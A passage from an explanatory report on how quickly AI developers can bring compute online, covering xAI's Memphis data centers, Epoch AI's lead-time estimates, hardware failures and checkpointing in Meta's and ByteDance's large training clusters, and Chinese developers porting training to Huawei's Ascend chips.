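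The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. The court refused on 19 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request on 30 October, ruling that the turbines do not count as mobile sources exempt from permits. The case can now go ahead.

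The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per day for each of the original 27 turbines, xAI would owe about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would bring in roughly $14 million to $16 million a day, so fines of this size would not outweigh the financial benefit of starting early. A court order to install pollution controls or switch off turbines could matter more because it might interrupt training.

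Gaffney describes a constant drone in the nearby neighborhood of Colonial Hills and says a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce it. One family there told her that the noise keeps their children awake and that they could not afford to move.

### How long it usually takes

Few developers can match Colossus. The time between deciding to acquire computing capacity and first using it is the lead time, and Epoch AI estimates that it rises with the size of the investment:

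| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

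A developer that receives chips from an existing stockpile can ignore the two rows about factories and most of the wait to buy GPUs. It still has to wait for the building and its power supply.

Colossus cost several billion dollars, so going by the table, it should have taken one to two years. Much of the time saved came from using an old factory. Epoch AI, which measures how long large American sites take using satellite images, permits and company statements, assumes by default that a site needs 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. Workers use that time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. xAI had a roof on the first day and 25,000 chips in place after about 100 days. That is about a third less time than the default, which is impressive, but a much smaller saving than a comparison with a two-year project would suggest.

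At other American sites, a developer that starts with bare land can wait more than 18 months for working capacity. Epoch AI's record for Google's data center in Midlothian, Texas, begins in October 2024 with no working capacity and shows the first 56,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Google's eastern Kansas City site also had nothing running after 18 months.

Epoch AI estimates from the lead times in the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It expects this to slow the growth of AI companies' total computing capacity, because investors will want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for a much larger one. Longer lead times delay each of those decisions, and the delays accumulate. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the added delays, Epoch AI expects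 that cluster around 2035.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why the effect could be weaker. Investors might learn to predict a model's earnings from benchmarks without waiting for its release. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government determined to build fast could pay for much more at once. Robots and AI-designed projects might speed up construction. Colossus is evidence that a company can drastically shorten a normal schedule. Epoch AI also says a tenfold increase might add only four months "instead of 8 months", which doesn't quite fit its headline figure of a year.

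The two Memphis sites offer a small test, since the same company built both in a hurry. Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in 122 days, and Colossus 2 reached 560,000 in about 402. That is 5.6 times the capacity for 280 extra days, which works out to

280 days ÷ log₁₀(5.6) ≈ 374 days per tenfold increase

or almost exactly a year. The comparison between the first site and the first 280,000 at the second gives only about eight months. Two sites prove little, and the newer one has faster chips, so it needed fewer of them for the same capacity. Still, the result suggests that a builder can be much faster than average and still need more time as its sites grow.

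Evidence from elsewhere suggests shorter waits. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but based on more recent data it projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. It also finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about tenfold in two years. Companies can sustain that pace despite long lead times by starting several large projects before finishing earlier ones.

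### Chips without buildings in the United States

Microsoft, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, had the opposite problem from Chinese companies in late 2025. Its CEO, Satya Nadella, said that it had GPUs in stock that it could not plug in: "I don't have warm shells to plug into." He did not say how many. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* explains that a shell is an empty data center with the power and water it needs to operate. Redmond Magazine (2025) suggests that the power shortage may explain why Microsoft slowed its data center construction earlier that year.

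Microsoft still lacked computing capacity in July 2026 and gave chips to its own Copilot products before Azure cloud customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). The shortage could reflect a lack of buildings, chips or both.

Moving abroad doesn't always solve the power problem. In October 2026, Microsoft withdrew from a planned site in Loughton, England, that was to open in 2027 with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. The local grid operator had indicated that the site might not get enough electricity until the early to mid 2030s, according to Ad Valorem's *Microsoft Walked Away From 23,040 GPUs Because the Grid Had No Power* (2026). Microsoft can send the chips elsewhere, but it has to find another site.

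### Whether China could power its chips faster

China is short of the best chips but generates about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States. It also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum, so the difference in dependable supply is smaller than the difference in added capacity.

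The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need 14.5% of the city's electricity but less than 0.1% of mainland China's. Data centers use 4 to 5% of American electricity, and Gaffney cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that they will use 9 to 17% by 2030. China therefore has more spare power than the United States for a sudden addition of chips, and for domestic chips that need more electricity to do the same work.

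A large national power supply does not guarantee a quick connection. xAI had only 8 megawatts even though its site was across the street from a 1.1-gigawatt power plant. A Chinese company would also need a big enough substation, liquid cooling and some way to smooth the swings in power demand from training. There is little good evidence on how fast Chinese companies install these. Epoch AI's figures for Alibaba's Zhangbei site jump from 66,000 H100-equivalents on 23 December 2025 to about 130,000 on 3 January 2026. That much capacity can't be built in 11 days, so the work must have started well before, but the figures don't show when.

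China's grid would probably help most with new sites, where an American developer might wait years for a connection or bring in its own turbines. It would help less in a building that already has power, because racks, pipes and network cables take time to install in any country. If Chinese crews work at the pace Epoch AI assumes for American ones, a company with a finished but empty building would need about five months to get its H200s training.

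## Networks and hardware failures in Meta's large clusters

Some of the five months needed to bring a finished but empty building into operation go into connecting the chips and finding defective ones. Hardware keeps failing after training starts, and failures stop the run more often in larger clusters. Meta has published detailed records from runs on 16,000 to 100,000 chips. At the upper end of that range, a developer that handles failures badly can lose more than half of its training time.

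### How a run divides the work

Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The training software also keeps a record of how it has recently adjusted each parameter. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these records take six times as much memory as the parameters. The total is about 5.7 terabytes, enough to fill 71 H100s before they process any text.

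Developers usually combine several methods of dividing the model and the training text among the chips:

| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share each large multiplication | Partial results, within every layer of the model |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each group of chips handles different layers | The output of one group's layers, which the next group needs |
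| Expert parallelism | Chips hold different "experts", parts of the model that each process only some of the text | Data on its way to the right expert and back |
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips runs a copy of the model on different text | Gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each parameter |

Llama 3 has no experts, so Meta relied mainly on the other three methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes a configuration with 16,384 H100s in 128 groups of 128. Each group ran one copy of the model on 16 servers with eight chips each. The eight chips in a server split each multiplication among them, and each server handled some of the model's 126 layers. At the end of every step, the 128 groups combined their gradients and updated the parameters.

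That update needs gradients from every group, so losing one group interrupts the whole run, as *SPARe* (2026) explains. A slow chip also holds up all the others. If one chip in a run of 100,000 works at 90% of normal speed and the rest have to wait for it, the developer loses as much computing as it would by switching off 10,000 chips. This also makes it hard to combine chips of unequal speed in one run.

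### Links inside a server and across the cluster

The eight chips in a server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection. Data going to another server passes through network cards and switches, which is about eight times slower, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), Meta's account of the communication software it built for Llama 4. Nvidia's newer racks extend NVLink to 72 chips, and Huawei uses optical links to connect even more.

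Distance also adds delay. In Meta's clusters, a message takes seven times as long to reach a chip in another rack as one in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone of the building, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange results constantly, so developers keep it inside a server. They use data parallelism over the longest distances because groups of chips can send most of their gradients while still computing.

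Meta can't avoid the longest distances, because its clusters of more than 100,000 chips take up several buildings. It saves money by installing less capacity at the top of the network. In the Llama 3 cluster, chips could communicate at full speed within blocks of 3,072, but the links between blocks could carry only about 14% of the traffic the chips could send. For Llama 4, Meta raised that share to about 36%.

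Meta also had to rewrite the software that moves the data. Nvidia's standard library for this, NCCL, copies data into a temporary buffer before sending it and copies it again on arrival. Meta's version sends it directly from one chip's memory to another's. Si and colleagues found that their changes shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%, which would save nearly 11 days in a 90-day run.

A developer can build the network with InfiniBand, a technology for supercomputers, or with a version of the Ethernet used in ordinary data centers. The AI company Imbue chose InfiniBand for its own cluster because Ethernet would have needed much more work and generally been less reliable, according to its setup guide, *From bare metal to a 70B model*. Meta used both for the Llama 3 family and tuned them until they performed equally well. It trained the largest model on Ethernet.

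xAI also chose Ethernet for Colossus. Each chip has its own network card, which can send 400 gigabits per second, and three layers of Nvidia switches connect the servers. It is unclear whether xAI designed the site's four halls to work together on a single run. If it didn't, the largest run possible at the site was smaller than the total number of chips suggests.

### Llama 3's failure record

Meta recorded every interruption during 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training in 2024. Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours.

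Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, or 35%. (The report prints 30.1%, which doesn't match its own count.) Meta later published the same kind of record for a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, in a paper by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*:

| Cause of unexpected interruptions | Llama 3, 16,384 chips | Later job, about 32,000 chips |
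|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 7% |
| The GPU's main memory | 17% | 23% |
| Software bugs | 13% | 7% |
| Network switches and cables | 8% | 5% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | negligible | 18% |
| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The overall rate fell by about 40%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop in GPU faults to earlier work on specific problems and to quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. New problems also appeared, including a firmware bug that prevented storage drives from accepting data.

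Although Llama 3's training run was interrupted every few hours, more than 90% of the time went to useful training. Automated systems handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. During useful training, utilization was 38 to 43%, with 41% in the main configuration on 16,384 chips. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives 37% of peak speed over the whole period, close to the 35% used in the earlier estimates of training time.

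Some faults are harder to deal with because they do not stop the run. A chip can slow down without failing. For example, Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the warmest hours. A chip can also make arithmetic errors without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong results then spread to every copy of the model when the groups combine their gradients. Google expected this to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023).

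In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to only seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous. ByteDance, which has had similar trouble, found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these faults.

### How often a run of 100,000 chips fails

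If each chip fails as often as before, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. Llama 3's rate gives

3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

or one interruption every 30 minutes. Other runs give very different answers. The first row of the table below is for OPT, an older Meta model, and comes from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of the field.

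| Training run | Chips | Time between interruptions | At the same rate with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 A100s | about 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |

Meta's own estimate for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. That is almost three times the rate of its job on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a newer cluster with a longer network may have had more faults.

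The failure rate can also change within a single cluster. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation in a cluster of 16,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The half-hour figure is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but a developer with a new cluster should plan for something worse.

### What it costs to save and restart

After a failure, the run has to repeat everything since its last checkpoint. Saving more often means repeating less work, but each save may pause the run. Suppose a save takes time *s*, the run saves once every *t*, and failures are *M* apart on average. Saving then takes up a share *s*/*t* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up another *t*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

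best interval = √(2 × *s* × *M*)

share of time lost = √(2 × *s* ÷ *M*)

For Llama 3's failure rate, *M* is 186 minutes. If each save takes one minute, the run should save about every 19 minutes, and it loses 10% of its time. With 100,000 chips and a failure every 30 minutes, it should save about every 8 minutes and loses 26%. Faster saves make a large difference:

| Pause for each save | Time lost with 16,384 chips | Time lost with 100,000 chips |
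|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 4% | 10% |
| 1 second | 1% | 3% |

Each save of Llama 3 during training probably took much less than a minute, since the run lost under 10% of its time to all causes combined. Meta's storage system could write 2 terabytes per second, enough to store the model's 5.7 terabytes in about three seconds.

These figures exclude restart time, which becomes the bigger problem at large scale. If restarting takes 10 minutes, a run that fails every 3.1 hours loses another 5% of its time, but one that fails every 30 minutes loses another 33%. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes at Meta's largest scale, even after a lot of work to shorten them. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

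Several steps make a restart slow. The system has to replace the broken server, which can take five minutes if it returns all the GPUs to the company's general pool and requests them again. The chips then have to reconnect. With Nvidia's standard library, this took more than four minutes at 96,000 chips, because some of the work grows with the square of the number of chips. Si and colleagues made the main part of this process up to 11 times faster, but Salpekar and colleagues later measured about 200 seconds to start all the connections on 98,000 chips. The first training step after a restart also takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to load data and prepare its programs again.

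### Spare machines and partial restarts

ByteDance reduced each of these losses with a system called ByteRobust. In a three-month training job on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs of the same generation as the H100, ByteRobust kept the run productive up to 97% of the time.

The system checks the hardware every few seconds and removes a machine as soon as it finds a clear fault. If tests show nothing wrong, it restarts the run in case the fault was temporary. If the run fails again, the system goes back to an earlier version of the training code, because engineers change the code during a long run and sometimes introduce bugs. As a last resort, it repeats part of the training on different groups of machines to see which group produces the error. Wan and colleagues report that this last step was necessary for only about 1% of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs.

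A run that freezes without an error message can waste far more time than one that crashes, because the communication software may by default wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting a problem. ByteDance's ByteRobust system looks for chips at a different point in the program from most others and removes the whole group they belong to. This typically removes six or seven healthy machines along with one or two bad ones, but ByteDance prefers that to leaving nearly 10,000 GPUs idle while engineers look for the exact cause.

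Replacement machines are already running, with their software loaded and tested. Few are needed because machines usually fail one at a time. Wan and colleagues calculate that four spares are enough 99% of the time for a job on 1,024 machines. ByteRobust also saves checkpoints in the servers' memory instead of remote storage, mostly while the chips are computing. In a test on 16,384 less powerful Nvidia chips, this shortened the pause for each save from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds, so the run could save after every step and would have to repeat less than one step of work after a failure.

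To avoid restarting the whole run after each failure, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue training. The repaired group then copies the current parameters from a working group and rejoins the run. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise the productive share of training time from 44% to 80%.

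The 80% figure comes from one short test at full scale and assumes that the whole cluster stops for three minutes per failure. In the test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and another 100 seconds when the group came back. Counting both pauses would lower the figure to about 72%. Part of the first pause came from a bug and from software that smooths out changes in power demand, and Meta says it has since solved both problems. In tests on 256 GPUs with much smaller models, Salpekar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in model quality from removing and adding groups.

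Google has used a similar method in a complete production run, training Gemini 2.5 on its own chips, called TPUs, in several data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each delayed it by only tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more under the previous method, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing.

The difference between these methods can add months to the absorption lag. Meta's H100s averaged about 450 trillion operations per second while training was under way, or 46% of their 16-bit peak. At that speed, the earlier example of 100,000 H200s and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take:

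| Share of time spent training | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 44% (restart everything after each failure) | 157 days |
| 80% (restart only the affected group) | 87 days |
| 93% (as in Google's run) | 74 days |

A developer that got 100,000 chips for the first time and had only ordinary restart software could therefore finish about two months later than Meta with the same hardware. It could shorten this delay by doing a smaller run first. Companies that receive 10,000 chips at a time, as Chinese buyers of the H200 have, don't face this problem yet, because a run of that size would fail only about every five hours at Llama 3's rate.

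### Bringing up a new cluster

Few developers publish how long it takes to get a new cluster working properly. xAI's 19 days at Colossus probably covered only one hall. Imbue needed "a few months" to set up its cluster of 4,088 H100s and train a 70-billion-parameter model on it. Imbue's guide describes what can go wrong.

About 10% of Imbue's 511 servers failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as broken power supplies and badly connected cables. Technicians had to reconnect internal cables in around a quarter of the servers. The network then turned out to be eight separate networks because of a design error. After workers rewired it, many of its 10,000 links still cut in and out. These faults appeared only under load, so Imbue wrote a program that sent as much data as possible through every link at once. Imbue then repaired or switched off the links that failed.

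Meanwhile, Imbue trained on the 100 to 200 machines that worked. Google designed its later hardware to make such an early start easier. Its 2018 system was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips, so one late part could delay the whole system. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that later generations use optical switches, which can connect any set of working racks, so each rack of 64 chips can begin work as soon as it passes its tests.

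A new cluster also becomes more reliable as its owner finds the worst machines. Imbue's rule of thumb is that 3% of machines in a cluster with the newest hardware break each week, but a few bad ones account for many of the failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster of 504 newer Nvidia B200s, also found that three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from training over 73 days. Imbue gradually built up a "golden" set of servers it could trust for its main run.

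Short tests can't find every problem. In the B200 cluster, tests on two to four servers missed a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 were working together. *Guard* (2026) describes "grey nodes", servers that pass the standard tests but slow down all the others after hours of real training. A developer therefore has to allow time for large trial runs, even if every server has passed its own checks.

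Advance testing and help from manufacturers both shorten the process. Meta tested its software for 100,000 GPUs before it had them, by simulating the cluster on ordinary processors. In the simulation, the step in which groups of GPUs agree on which groups are healthy took nine seconds. Engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later performed the same way. The Allen Institute for AI, which trained the open model OLMo 2 on two new clusters, found problems ranging from loose cables to servers listed in the wrong order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls the hardware vendors' help indispensable.

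Even an experienced company keeps improving its software after training begins. ByteDance's 9,600-GPU job reached 1.25 times its initial speed, and another job on the same cluster reached 1.58 times. The second job trained a mixture-of-experts model, which needed more custom code. It had 125 incidents in one month, while the first had 175 in three months.

ByteDance would start with an advantage if Beijing let it use more H200s. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the chips in those jobs, and a batch of 10,000 would be about as many as they used, so most of ByteDance's code, tests and repair methods should still work. A developer that switches to a new kind of chip can reuse less of its earlier work. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many training jobs on one recently introduced accelerator failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun, and that engineers had to test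 every server before letting a job use it.

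## Training on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the V4 models, reportedly found it hard to switch to a new kind of chip in 2025. It had become famous early that year with R1, a reasoning model trained on Nvidia hardware. Chinese officials then encouraged it to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips from Huawei, which leads China's AI chip industry.

The attempt failed, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*. The hardware was unstable, the links between chips were slow, and CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, had too many limitations. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's data centers, but they never completed a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. R2 missed its planned May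 2025 launch, partly because of these problems and partly because Nvidia GPUs were scarce in China.

The account rests on anonymous sources. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* puts their number at three, but it summarizes the same newspaper report, so it is not independent confirmation. The story is plausible, because other companies have needed similar help. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to adapt their training code. Developers often complain that CANN crashes, has many bugs and is poorly documented.

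### What CUDA and CANN contain

CUDA and CANN are each a collection of programs that sit between a developer's model and the chips. They have similar parts:

| Part | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and compiler | Turns an engineer's code into instructions for the chip | CUDA C++, nvcc | Ascend C, BiSheng |
| Operator libraries | Supply fast, ready-made versions of common calculations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator library |
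| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Framework support | Lets models written in a general framework run on the chip | Built into PyTorch | A PyTorch plug-in, and Huawei's own framework, MindSpore |
| Debugging tools | Find errors and show which steps are slow | Nsight, Compute Sanitizer | MindStudio |

Most researchers rarely touch the lower layers. They write a model in PyTorch, the most widely used framework, and PyTorch calls a library for each calculation. If CANN has a good version of every calculation in the model, the switch can be fairly easy. Huawei also offers MindSpeed, which adapts Nvidia's Megatron software for dividing a model among many chips. The training code for *Long-VITA* (2025), a model that handles long videos and texts, was first written for Ascend with MindSpeed and later transferred to GPUs.

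Frontier developers have a harder time because they write their own code for many calculations to get more speed out of the hardware. They also depend on software that has had years of bug fixes. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007, and Huawei released CANN more than a decade later. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware, so Huawei had few large runs to draw on when improving CANN.

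### Moving one operation from CUDA to CANN

Suppose a developer's model repeatedly multiplies data by the parameters of several experts, rearranges the result and converts it to a different number format. For Nvidia chips, the developer's engineers have combined these three steps into one small program, called a kernel, so that the chip can pass results directly between steps instead of writing them to its main memory and reading them back.

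The kernel does not run on an Ascend chip, which has a different internal design. Its Cube units multiply matrices (grids of numbers), its Vector units do simpler arithmetic, and the programmer has to manage much of the data movement between them. The engineers first check whether CANN already has a version that combines the three steps. If it has only the separate steps, they can run the model straight away, but more slowly.

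To get the speed back, they write a new kernel. They cut the matrices into blocks that suit the Cube, which multiplies 16-by-16 blocks, and have the Vector units convert one block while the Cube multiplies the next. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei combined the same sequence of steps. For one common matrix size, the combined version was about 85% faster than the separate steps.

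The engineers also have to write and test the reverse calculation, which training uses to work out how each number contributed to the model's error. They check the results against a slower, more precise version run on an ordinary processor. Some difference is normal, and for 16-bit numbers Liu and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.004 if the calculation involves fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.2 if it involves 200,000. The engineers then connect the kernel to the framework, try it on many chips at once, and do the same for every other custom operation in the model.

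### Why the same model gives different numbers

Two chips can both work correctly and still produce slightly different results, because they store numbers with limited precision and may add them in a different order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a longer format, which reduces these differences but does not eliminate them.

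Most of these differences are harmless, but a real bug can look much the same at first and then ruin a model over weeks of training. To find real bugs, Liu and colleagues begin with a tiny model on one chip. They give both platforms the same starting parameters and data and compare the model's "loss", a measure of its error. If the first loss differs, the fault is probably in the forward calculation. If the difference appears only after the first update, they check the gradients or the rule for updating the parameters. If everything matches, they add chips and enlarge the model until the difference returns, then compare the intermediate numbers on the two platforms.

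The engineers used this method to solve a problem before a run on thousands of chips. The losses on two hardware platforms started out identical but then diverged. The engineers found that the two software frameworks handled weight decay differently. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. A mistake in it doesn't stop the run or produce an error message, so without the comparison the company could have spent months training a worse model.

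### Faults that appear only at scale

Some mistakes are impossible on a single chip. For example, if the software fails to combine the gradients from different groups of chips, a test with only one group will still pass. Rare faults are also hard to find on small systems. A fault that affects each chip once in 10,000 days would appear about every three years on an eight-chip server but almost daily on 8,192 chips.

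Small delays matter more in large runs too, since every chip waits for the slowest. Each server has ordinary processors that prepare data and send instructions to the AI chips. If a monitoring program briefly occupies one of these processors, the AI chip waiting for its instructions starts its next task late. China Telecom reserved some processors for training and moved background programs to the rest. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, says this sped up training by 1 to 2% on 512 chips but 5 to 10% on 8,192.

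A power-saving feature caused an even larger loss. Built-in software slows Ascend chips down when they appear to be idle, based on how long each operation takes. Mixture-of-experts models use many very short operations, so chips slowed down during training. Liu and colleagues report that changing the setting made jobs on 4,096 chips 25 to 30% faster.

Dividing the model among the chips takes further trial and error. China Telecom's engineers spent about 30 minutes checking whether each plan fitted into memory, then tried promising plans on thousands of chips for an hour each. They often had only four hours at a time on the cluster, so finding a good plan took about seven days. They later wrote a program that estimates each plan's speed in advance, which cut the search to half a day.

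A company expecting Ascend chips could convert its code and check its numerical results on a few borrowed servers. But it would find many of the faults that appear at scale only once it had the full cluster, so dealing with them would add directly to the absorption lag.

### Runs that worked

Several developers have completed large runs on Chinese chips. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model to use only domestic hardware for its training. More detailed reports have followed:

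| Model and developer | Chips | Parameters | Utilization | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, Huawei (April 2025) | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion | 52% | about 77 days (estimate) |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei (May 2025) | about 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion | 30% | — |
| TeleChat3, China Telecom (December 2025) | up to 8,192 Ascend | up to 1.1 trillion | — | — |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan (June 2026) | over 50,000 unnamed domestic | 1.6 trillion | 30% (assumed) | about 33 days (estimate) |
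| Xing 4, China Telecom (November 2026) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 285 billion | — | — |

Huawei's first result shows higher utilization than the 41% Meta reached with Llama 3, but on chips with a lower peak speed. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports utilization of about 43% after engineers balanced the work among the chips, and over 52% after they combined more operations and made chips exchange data while computing. Assuming Huawei used its 910B chip, which Blablová and Rahman list at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, each chip did about 196 trillion useful operations per second, roughly half as many as each of Meta's H100s.

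Pangu Ultra is also a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text. Its training compute is roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). With 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The time needed is then

1.07 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8,192 × 376 × 10¹² × 0.52) ≈ 6.7 million seconds, or 77 days

not counting interruptions.

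Most leading Chinese models are now mixture-of-experts models, which need less arithmetic for their size but much more communication between chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's first setup for training the model reached only 18.9% utilization on about 4,000 chips. After improving communication, memory use and the balance between experts, the team reached 30.0% on about 6,000. A run that takes 90 days at 30% would take 143 days at 18.9%, so immature software can add nearly two months even when nothing crashes.

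Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip. The team built a simulator that predicted training time to within about 11%, and used it to compare some 10,000 possible designs. The best had 61 layers and ran nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical design with 66. China Telecom similarly built Xing 4 with 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which gave the Cube units larger multiplications and raised training speed by about 10%.

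Xing 4 came out on 23 November 2026. A preview version placed third among six models in two tests by the Chinese organization SuperCLUE, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). China Telecom is already training a trillion-parameter version.

Huawei helped to build TeleChat3, and Pangu is its own model, so neither shows that a company could do as well without Huawei's help. Meituan, best known for food delivery, is a more useful test. It says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips without a training failure forcing it back to an earlier checkpoint. The company has not named the chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) suggests they were Huawei's 910B or something similar, because Meituan said each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out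 Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes.

They estimate LongCat-2.0's training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which keeps the total low. Their estimate that the run took 33 days assumes the same 30% utilization as Pangu Ultra MoE and allows for time lost to failures. They consider productive shares of the run time from 75% down to 40%, which give durations of about 27 to 51 days. Meituan hasn't published the actual duration or utilization.

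LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence that a Chinese company can keep tens of thousands of domestic chips working together, but weaker evidence about frontier training. The estimated training compute of both LongCat-2.0 and Pangu Ultra is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's, and in outside tests LongCat-2.0 performs about as well as small, inexpensive models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

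In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions at a private meeting, and a transcript leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated him and that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round, which suggests that the transcript is genuine, although it may contain errors.

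The ratio of four to one depends on the use. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared Huawei's chips with the GB300, a top Blackwell chip:

| What is compared | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Peak speed, and inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Large training runs in practice | 8 to 10 |

Liang's figure is therefore fair for inference. For a large training run, his 16,000 chips would replace only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The training ratio comes from a model of the hardware rather than a direct test, so it is less certain than the memory comparison.

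DeepSeek had trouble with older Ascend chips, perhaps partly because it trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support. The newer Ascend 950 series supports them, so DeepSeek would have less to change. If all 16,000 chips were 950DTs, the version with faster memory, and DeepSeek stopped using them for anything but training, they could supply V4 Pro's training compute in about two months, on Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's assumptions.

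A frontier-scale run would be far harder. On the same assumptions, 50,000 950DTs would need 2.8 years to match the scale of Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, and even all of them together would need more than five months.

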